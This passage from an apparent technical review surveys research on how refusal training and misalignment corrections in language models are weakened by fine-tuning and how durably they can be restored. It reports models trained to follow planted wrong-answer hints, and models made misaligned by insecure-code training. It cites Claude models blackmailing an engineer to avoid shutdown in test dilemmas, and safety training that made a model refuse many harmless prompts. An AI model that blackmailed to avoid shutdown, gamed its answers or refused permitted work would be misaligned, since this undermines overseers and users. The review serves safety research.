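If refusal training is shallow because of its examples, different examples should make it deeper. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half of the refusals came immediately, and the other half came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off. The training data also included ordinary instructions, answered by the model itself, to preserve its usual behaviour.

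The model's KL divergence from the base model on harmful answers became much higher at later tokens. When the model was given forty tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The single-step formula explains why these examples affect text deeper in the answer. Where the refusal begins, the model may give the harmful answer's next token a probability of 0.5. A refusal is very improbable there, so the logit of its first token rises by nearly the full step size, while the harmful token's logit falls by half the step size. This directly suppresses the later text, which ordinary refusals never do. Each example does this at only one position, and with 128 interrupted answers spread over 100 possible lengths, each length gets one or two examples per pass. Most of the effect at any given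 depth must therefore carry over from examples at other depths.

Lyu and colleagues trained two models from Llama-2-7B-Chat, one on ordinary refusals and the other on refusals that always followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They used the same requests and refusals for both, then measured each model's share of harmful completions after harmful openings of different lengths.

| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | After ordinary refusal training | After recovery training |
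|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 9.0% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 20.9% |

Training on more refusals did not by itself affect later parts of the response. Putting harmful text before the same refusals in training did, though the effect weakened as the harmful opening grew longer than those in training. The model seems to have learned to recover from openings of roughly the lengths used in training, including some that were somewhat shorter or longer, while keeping the ability to write harmful text.

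The completion rates and the KL divergence cannot show how much of this is suppression in the strict sense. If a refusal became likely enough at every position, it would outcompete the harmful text and produce the same figures. The formula predicts both effects. Comparing the odds of the harmful answer's next token against an unrelated token, before and after recovery training, would show how much each contributes.

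### Safety training for models that reason first

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer begins hundreds or thousands of tokens into the output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained such models, ranging from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. They began with a short round of SFT on examples that assess a request before refusing it. They then used GRPO with separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering safe and useful advice.

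They report that the KL divergence between the trained and original models stayed high throughout the output on safety data and low on general data. This is the opposite of the pattern in Llama-2 and Gemma, and it suggests that safety training need not be shallow. But the two measurements are not directly comparable. They started from a reasoning model that already answered questions rather than a base model. More importantly, the meaning of a sustained divergence depends on the text used to measure it. If the text was harmful answers, the divergence would mean that the trained model had become less inclined to continue them, but if it was the trained model's own refusals, the divergence might only reflect a new way of reasoning about requests, which the original model would not have predicted.

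The benchmark scores give some support to the idea of a deeper change. One benchmark scores the safety of the reasoning separately from that of the final answer. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Safe final answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 24.6 |
| GRPO with a single safety reward | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| GRPO with separate rewards | 98.9 | 77.9 |

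Training with a single reward made the answers almost completely safe but hardly changed the reasoning score. This resembles shallow alignment, except that the change is at the end of the output rather than the beginning. Training with separate rewards changed both. One of those rewards assessed the safety of the reasoning, so the higher reasoning score shows that the model learned what it was trained to do. It doesn't show whether the model would also resist continuing harmful text. The 671-billion-parameter model's safe-reasoning score improved similarly, from 38.0 to 73.0.

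The training also made the model refuse more requests that only looked harmful. Across three sets of harmless prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training, with rewards for recognising them as harmless and answering them, reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

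## Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can undo refusal training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, and the model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA training, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

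A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. The refusal rate alone can't show which. To find out, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of 138 fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

### Which data weaken refusal

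Cao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune eight aligned chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples from each, and repeated every run with three random seeds, which gave 120 models. Another 18 came from full fine-tuning of two of the chat models on three of the datasets.

Each model then responded to 288 harmful requests. Two language models labelled every response as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if the share of compliant responses rose by at least 10 percentage points, which it did in 84 of the 138 models. The table covers the LoRA runs on seven of the eight chat models.

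| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | 0 points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | −1 point |

All three GSM8K exceptions came from one model, OLMo-2-13B. The eighth chat model followed the same pattern as the others, with smaller rises. Cao and colleagues tried full fine-tuning only on the three instruction datasets. It weakened refusal every time, and the resulting models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

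Instruction data may do more damage because harmful requests are usually phrased as instructions too. "List three ways to save money" resembles a request for help with fraud more closely than a word problem does. That similarity would make K larger in Ren and Sutherland's formula, so more of each update would carry over to harmful requests. The OLMo result suggests that phrasing isn't the whole explanation.

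### A probe fitted once

To test whether the models still distinguished the two kinds of request, Cao and colleagues used linear probes, each of which scores a model's internal state at one layer and one token:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state, a long list of numbers, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. Cao and colleagues chose w and b so that 432 harmful requests scored high and 432 harmless ones scored low in the aligned model. They then applied the probe unchanged to every fine-tuned version of that model, using the 288 harmful evaluation requests and 288 new harmless ones.

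The frozen probe works only if the information is still where it was before fine-tuning. A new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model would have shown only that the information is somewhere in the model, because it could use any direction that happens to separate the requests.

They read the models at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

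They measured the results in two ways. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It barely changes once the two groups are far apart, so they also calculated the separation:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

The table gives the share of the aligned model's d′ that remained after fine-tuning, as a median over models.

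| Probe | Request's last token: refusal weakened | Request's last token: refusal kept | Last token before the answer: refusal weakened | Last token before the answer: refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refitted to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
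| Length of the request, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The frozen probe worked as well as before at the request's last token in all 138 models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. In the models with weakened refusal, the internal states typically moved by about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless state, but the two groups stayed as far apart along the probe's direction as before.

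At the last token before the answer, the representations of harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while those of harmless requests did not move. Across all 138 models, those that kept a smaller share of the separation between the two tended to show a larger rise in harmful compliance (rank correlation −0.87). The probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests well at that token, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

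A probe can still rank most harmful requests above harmless ones after such a loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful ones score 8, the spread is 1, and the probe flags anything above 4. Where refusal weakened, the gap typically shrank to 0.53 times its original size and the spread grew to 1.3 times. In the example, these changes lower the harmful average to 4.24 and d′ from 8 to about 3.3. A random harmful request still outscores a random harmless one 99% of the time, but about 43% of harmful requests now fall below the old threshold. In the real models, the median share below the threshold was 39%.

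The probe for request length is a control. Every fine-tuning run trains the model's answers, so some change is likely at the token where answers begin, whatever the probe measures. The length probe lost separation there even in models whose refusals held. The harmfulness probe lost less separation than the length probe in those models but much more in models with weakened refusals, so general disturbance at that token can't explain its loss.

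### What the probes settle

These results rule out the simplest version of forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The AUROC of 0.9987 may overstate that distinction, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and the probe may have partly learned to tell the datasets apart. On requests from new sources, the probe performed worse even in the aligned models, and the models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation. Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the distinction somewhat, but far too little to explain the rise in compliance.

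As with the letter-counting probes of Jain and colleagues, decoding the information doesn't show that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The result at the request's last token could mean that the model still detects harm but has stopped acting on it, or that this particular signal never had much effect on refusals.

The probe at the second token, just before the answer, probably measures an inclination to refuse, which would partly explain its strong correlation with actual refusals. Most of the aligned models refuse nearly every harmful request and answer nearly every harmless one, so a probe fitted there can't easily separate "this is harmful" from "I am about to refuse". In the aligned models, this probe also flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, which such models often refuse, while the probe at the request's last token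 flagged only 1% to 6% of them.

The separation is still useful alongside the refusal rate because it shows changes that haven't yet altered the answers. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps and finished at 0.45. Compliance had by then risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The models always gave their most likely next token in these tests, so a model would still refuse every time if the probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.95 to 0.55.

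The probe also gave lower scores to requests that weakened models complied with than to those they still refused. The medians were 0.39 and 0.62, on a scale where the aligned model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful one scores 1. The aligned model's scores poorly predicted which requests the weakened models would comply with, so these weren't mainly borderline cases before fine-tuning.

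### The probability of a refusal opening

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, measured the probability of refusing directly, though after fine-tuning on harmful rather than harmless data. They added up the probabilities that a model gave to 22 refusal openings after each of 48 harmful requests. In five aligned models, the total was between 0.52 and 0.92 before fine-tuning, and between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it fell from 0.86 to 0.05, which cut the odds of a refusal opening by a factor of more than 100.

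A list of stock opening phrases misses refusals that are worded differently. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on safety answers that kept the explanation of why the request was harmful but not the refusal sentence. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, the same as when the refusal sentence was included. The drop that Tian and colleagues measured does reflect lost refusals, because the models went on to give harmful answers about 95% of the time.

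A model can assign a high probability to a refusal opening and still produce harmful content. After Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful programming data, it gave refusal openings a probability above 0.9 for 32 of 110 harmful requests, but went on to produce harmful content in 22 of those cases. Harmful training examples include the harmful text itself, so they raise the probability of a harmful response's later tokens as well as its opening. Harmless examples don't include such text, so harmful content may follow a likely refusal opening less often after harmless training.

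The closest measurement for harmless data comes from Guo and colleagues, who fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that had received extra refusal training, using 100 Alpaca examples. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to its internal state at each layer, to see which tokens already had high logits at the position where the answer begins. The logits of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, as they had before fine-tuning, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

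Guo and colleagues also copied internal states from the original model into the model fine-tuned on harmless data. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones before fine-tuning. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change, but the figure is weak evidence for that. Only a rescaling and the LM head come after the final layer, so the copied state carries nearly all of the original model's prediction, wherever in the network the change arose.

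### More answering or less refusing

Refusals could become rarer because training boosts answering enough to overtake them, or because it pushes refusals down. The invented example below starts with a harmful request that the aligned model refuses 90% of the time. One column changes only the logit of the answering opening and the other changes only the logit of the refusal opening, but both end with the same refusal rate.

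| Opening | Before | Answering boosted | Refusal pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Answer to the request | 0.05 | 0.947 | 0.475 |
| Unrelated | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.0095 |
| All others | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.466 |
| Odds of refusal against the unrelated opening | 900 to 1 | 900 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The only way to distinguish a refusal that fine-tuning suppressed from one it left unboosted is to compare the refusal's probability with that of an unrelated opening. Guo and colleagues compared refusal words only with compliant ones, and that comparison shifts toward compliance whether refusals were suppressed or left unboosted. The rise in refusal logits across layers doesn't help either, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

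The single-step formula suggests that fine-tuning on most harmless data weakens refusals more by boosting the training answers than by suppressing refusals directly. When someone asks for a dinner recipe, an aligned model gives a refusal almost no probability, say 0.001, so SFT barely lowers the refusal's logit there. It can raise the logit of the training answer's opening by hundreds of times that amount, and because the weights are shared, that logit can also rise on harmful requests.

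But some harmless requests trigger refusals, and on those the formula predicts a strong downward push on refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless examples weaken refusal more when the aligned model would have refused them. Suppression could also arise without any refused examples, though this is speculative. Many refusals and many friendly replies begin with the word "I". Training on answers that go straight to the content would make "I" less likely as the first word after ordinary requests, and this effect could spread to harmful ones.

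Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. The GSM8K and MedQA runs each trained a model on 1,600 examples of answering without a refusal, and they rarely changed how it treated harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers did far less damage. Practice at answering is therefore not enough to weaken refusals, and the model also has to learn answers it would not have given.

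Ordinary instruction data most likely reduce refusals mainly by boosting a direct style of answering, which spreads to harmful requests phrased in a similar way. They probably also suppress refusals when they include requests that the model would have refused. Measuring the odds of a refusal relative to an unrelated opening, before and after training on harmless data, would test this.

### How easily refusals come back

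Refusals lost in fine-tuning on harmless data return quickly with safety training. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, without retraining. In a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model given extra training on about 10,000 refusals, this opening cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In one given only 256 extra refusals, it cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

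Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model kept what it needs to refuse. The results are consistent with that, but neither test includes a model that never had refusal training. Qi and colleagues showed that supplying an apology also reduces harmful answers from base models, and ten examples might teach the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a good deal about refusing.

### How reliable refusal rates are

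Much of this evidence depends on counting refusals, and the counts vary for reasons unrelated to the training data. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also changed when they repeated the test on the same model, because sampling produced different answers, and fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral.

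Cao and colleagues removed sampling noise by always taking the most likely token, but the three seeds for a given model and dataset still differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 model-dataset combinations, only some seeds counted as weakened. A single run is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is safe to train on.

Safety classifiers can also mislabel replies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included multiple-choice science questions. Some models then answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe. One Qwen model's harmfulness score rose from 27% to 49% after this training, and much of that rise may come from such errors.

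The choice of benchmark can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

Even an accurate count of refusals doesn't measure how many answers are harmful, because a model can respond to a harmful request with a safe answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same answers with one evaluator for compliance and another for harmfulness, and compliance was generally higher. Many of the answers that weren't refusals were still safe, for instance because they explained the risks or gave only general information. In the smallest Llama model, compliance rose between the first and fifth passes through Alpaca while harmfulness fell. Fraser and colleagues saw the same gap with requests for hate speech, which a fine-tuned Llama model sometimes fulfilled with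 essentially harmless text.

The study of 138 models avoids several of these problems. Its judges had separate labels for deflections and incoherent text, so neither counted as compliance. The link between the probe and compliance also doesn't depend on where the 10-point cutoff is set. The two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases for the seven chat models trained with LoRA, and in 93.3% after full fine-tuning, where the answers were less fluent. But no human checked the labels, and the judges saw at most the first 128 tokens of each answer, so they would have missed any answer that opened with a refusal and turned harmful after that point.

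## Misbehaviour trained in and then trained out

Most unwanted behaviour arises during a model's ordinary training, so researchers seldom have a version of the model that never learned it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained misbehaviour into models and kept the originals for comparison. They tried several ways of removing the misbehaviour, then retrained the corrected models to see how easily it returned.

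### Two misbehaving models

He et al. trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They took 2,000 questions with worked solutions by GPT-5 and, in 80% of them, added a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Some hints claimed that a professor had given the answer, and others looked like grading code, metadata or a system note. In the training answers to these questions, the model reasons normally, breaks off when it notices the hint, then resumes reasoning and gives the planted answer. The other 20% had no hint and kept their correct solutions.

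The other model was trained on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Such training is known to cause harmful behaviour far outside programming; for example, the model might tell a bored user to try expired medication. A judge model marked 29.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

Misleading hints triggered the cheating, so to remove it, He and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 new questions with such hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model has no such trigger, so they used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers written by Claude Opus.

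### Removing the hint-following

SFT trained the cheating model on the honest answers. Gradient ascent reversed the SFT objective on the cheating answers to make them less likely, and included ordinary SFT on questions without hints, intended to preserve normal answering. GRPO sampled four answers to each hinted question and gave +1 for the right option and −1 for the planted one. PEARL, the paper's own method, is a version of GRPO that also starts from partly misaligned answers.

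He and colleagues then asked each model 200 new questions, with and without a hint. The hint-following rate counts only the questions the model got right without the hint. It is the share of these on which the model switched to the planted option when the hint was there. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Stage | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Hint-following |
|---|---|---|---|
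| Original model | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% |
| After the bad training | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| Then SFT | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% |
| Then gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% |
| Then GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% |
| Then PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% |

The original model already followed about a quarter of the hints, so the bad training strengthened an existing tendency. SFT, GRPO and PEARL all reduced that tendency to far below its original level. They are very unlikely to have erased the ability to follow hints, because this only requires reading the hint and copying a letter, and the model needs both skills for other tasks.

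The smaller differences in the table are not reliable. Each rate is based on only about 115 questions, so PEARL's 2.0% is about two questions per run and SFT's 5.9% is about seven. When He and colleagues tested the original model again in another experiment, its rate was 32.6% instead of 26.1%.

At 2.0%, the hints may no longer influence the model. A model that answers the same question twice sometimes switches to a wrong option without any hint, and some of those switches would be to the planted option by chance. Comparing how often the model switched to the planted option and to each of the other wrong options would show whether the hints still had an effect.

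### The damage from gradient ascent

On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent cut hint-following from 71.9% to 0.6%, compared with 3.9% after SFT and 1.6% after PEARL, but it did so by damaging the model, not by selectively suppressing the behaviour. Accuracy on hinted questions was only 0.7%. No question had more than ten options, so a model that picked options at random would have been right at least 10% of the time. The model must therefore have rarely given a usable answer, planted or otherwise, which fits He and colleagues' remark that gradient ascent made the models' responses incoherent.

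Without hints, the same model still got 39.5% right. The training data probably explain why the damage was mostly limited to hinted questions. Each cheating answer consists mainly of ordinary reasoning, with a few sentences about the hint. Gradient ascent makes the whole answer less likely, including the ordinary reasoning that follows a hint. The examples meant to preserve normal answers contained no hints, so they did little to protect reasoning on hinted questions.

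Gradient ascent also keeps pushing down tokens that it has already made very unlikely. Each step lowers a token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the push is strongest when p is close to zero. The squeezing effect then moves the lost probability to the tokens the model already favours. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) attributes the general damage to the gradient ascent loss having no lower limit.

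Their alternative, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the targeted facts. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that can't exceed a fixed value. If q is the model's probability for the next token of "No idea", the pushes on all the logits add up to

q(1 − q) log[(1 + q)/q]

For ordinary SFT on the same words, the total is 2(1 − q). At q = 0.001, JensUn's total is 0.007, compared with 2.0 for SFT. At q = 0.5, the totals are 0.27 and 1.0. Because JensUn starts gently, a second loss term has time to take effect and keep the model's other answers close to the original's. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained this way failed every targeted question in all the wordings that Singh and colleagues tried. It recovered little when they fine-tuned it on unrelated topics, but retraining on the facts themselves is a harder test.

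### Learning to recover from a bad start

Plain GRPO also failed on Qwen3-4B. The model still followed 74.8% of the hints, and its accuracy without hints fell to 25.1%. GRPO needs some good answers to reward, and after the bad training the model got only 9.7% of hinted questions right. If every sample had that chance of being right, about two thirds of the groups of four would contain no right answer. One pass of SFT before GRPO reduced hint-following to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was only 40.8%, compared with 47.4% after SFT alone.

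PEARL, from He and colleagues, trains the model from more starting points. They sampled 50 answers per question from the cheating model, kept those that ended with the planted option, and cut them off at random points within the first 256 tokens. During training, the model answers each question from the beginning and also continues two of these fragments. The reward depends only on the text the model adds. The idea builds on Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety alignment. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL worked without prior SFT and kept 49.7% accuracy without hints, the highest of any correction method.

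PEARL's results seem to depend on sampling and scoring the model's own recoveries, as well as on showing it bad starts. Another method, Prefix-SFT, used the same kind of fragments, each followed by a sentence in which the model changes its mind and then an honest answer. It left hint-following on GPT-OSS-20B at 8.4%, no better than ordinary SFT. PEARL also samples up to three times as many answers per question as GRPO, which could explain some of its advantage.

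### Retraining on the cheating answers

He and colleagues tested how long the corrections last by training the corrected models on cheating answers again. The table gives hint-following rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Correction | Before retraining | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
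| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Five hundred examples had little effect, but 2,000 raised every model except PEARL's above the original 26.1%. In a separate comparison, GRPO with eight samples per question instead of four ended at "over 20%", so much of PEARL's advantage on this task may come from the extra sampling. These figures don't show whether relearning took less training than learning did. The 70.3% in the first table came from three passes through 2,000 examples, and the results don't include the original model after the same retraining.

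On Qwen3-4B, the effect of plain SFT lasted longer than PEARL's. After 500 examples, both models followed about 7.5% of hints, but after 2,000 the SFT model's rate was much lower. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits from data aimed directly at the hints. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT used the same data on GPT-OSS-20B and its effect lasted no longer than GRPO's.

Like refusals, these corrections can weaken when a model is later trained on harmless data. After further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model corrected with SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% in the one corrected with GRPO, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the one corrected with PEARL.

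After training on ordinary reasoning examples, all three Qwen3-4B models followed between 4.0% and 5.2% of hints. One of them had still followed 74.8% after GRPO failed to correct it, and the reasoning examples brought it down to 5.2%. Ordinary reasoning data thus removed the cheating about as well as methods designed to do so, so the low final rates are little evidence of how durable the earlier corrections were.

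### Retraining on insecure code

For the insecure-code model, the published results do include the original model's first training on the same data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B. In this experiment, GRPO and PEARL each followed one pass of SFT.

| Model | Before training on insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
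| Corrected with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Corrected with gradient ascent | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Corrected with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Corrected with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The case for PEARL is stronger here than on the hints, because He and colleagues also compared GRPO and PEARL using the same number of samples per question, 24. After retraining with SFT on 18,000 examples, 1.50% of the GRPO model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. GRPO with eight samples ended at 3.22%, so the extra sampling roughly halved the rebound, and starting from bad answers, as PEARL does, removed most of what remained. Before retraining, the rates were similar, at 0.25% for GRPO and 0.13% for PEARL.

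GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards for GRPO and PEARL and also judged the final answers, so the models might have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores well. But with Qwen3-235B as the judge, the PEARL model still had 0.5% misaligned answers after 18,000 examples, while the SFT model had 13.3%. On 48 questions not used in training, the rates were 2.0% for PEARL and 10.4% for SFT. All these tests use open-ended questions, so they don't show whether the corrected models still write insecure code when asked to program.

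Reasoning data did not bring this misbehaviour back. In the SFT model, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### When a behaviour counts as erased

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that restoring a dangerous capability after its removal should take about as much effort as creating it from scratch, which is the standard this report uses for "erased". The paper also treats partial progress towards that standard as valuable.

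Even plain SFT passes on the insecure-code model if the only test is how much training it takes to bring the misbehaviour back. After 18,000 examples of insecure code, the corrected model misbehaved in 14.8% of answers, while the original model, training on them for the first time, did so in 26.5%. This doesn't prove that SFT erased the misbehaviour, because the corrected model had also trained on 500 safe answers that the original never saw. Those answers might protect any model against insecure code, even one that kept some of the old behaviour. A fairer control would be the original model after training on the same 500 answers. If the corrected model learned to misbehave faster than that control, some effect of its earlier training on insecure code must have survived.

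*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", holds that an unlearned model should behave indistinguishably from one retrained without the unwanted data, even if it loses useful abilities that depended on that data. Under this definition, unlearning the cheating examples would return GPT-OSS-20B's hint-following to 26.1%. PEARL's 2.0% is better for a developer, but it counts as suppression, not unlearning.

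The two standards can also give different results for a model whose behaviour matches the original's. Such a model might still relearn the cheating in a few training steps, so it would pass a behavioural test but fail one that measures how much training relearning takes. A definition that requires the two models to be indistinguishable would rule this out only if the comparison included further training.

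In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the published unlearning methods used on these models appear to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

### Suppression during pretraining

Knowledge may be easier to keep out of a model than to remove. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this by training models from scratch, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. When training some models, they also followed every 50 ordinary steps with one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

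They compared this with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal representations of the targeted text towards a random direction. They also tried hiding individual medical tokens instead of removing whole documents. They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

| Method | Change in loss on general text, largest model | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
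|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | −0.02 | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Hiding individual tokens | +0.06 | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then RMU | +0.06 | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

The model trained on filtered documents comes closest to one that never had the knowledge, so the baseline is the amount of training needed to teach it medicine. At the largest model size, RMU raised that amount by about half and suppression during pretraining raised it twentyfold. The effect of suppression grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. However, they applied RMU to a model that had already missed most of the medical text, so the comparison shows how well each method keeps a model from learning medicine, not how well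 it erases medicine the model already knows.

The yardstick of 0.10 million tokens is surprisingly low, only 0.0005% of the roughly 20 billion tokens the largest model trained on. So little text can't teach much medicine, so the model was probably adapting to the style and vocabulary of PubMed articles, or using related knowledge that the filter had missed. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models predicted correct answers to medical questions. On this measure, the suppressed model was still behind the one trained on filtered documents when they stopped fine-tuning after roughly 16 million tokens. Suppression therefore seems to have hindered the learning of medicine itself, not just the style of medical articles.

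Gradient ascent had left Qwen3-4B unable to answer hinted questions, but it did little general harm here, probably because 50 steps of ordinary training followed each step of ascent and could repair the damage. The harm was greater in biology, the field closest to medicine. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than in the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 higher for document filtering alone.

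### How far a correction carries over

A correction can survive retraining and still cover only the situations it was trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined this in Claude models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to do this. The paper concludes that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when Claude had to act with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

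They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the harmful action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
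| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on good behaviour in nearly the same situations helped surprisingly little. The single-step formula suggests that SFT raised the probability of these training answers only slightly, because their tokens were probably likely already. The model already behaved well 78% of the time, and Claude had written the answers in its usual manner. The answers with ethical reasoning contained more that was new to the model. The quality of that reasoning also mattered. Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that final rewrite the rate was 19%.

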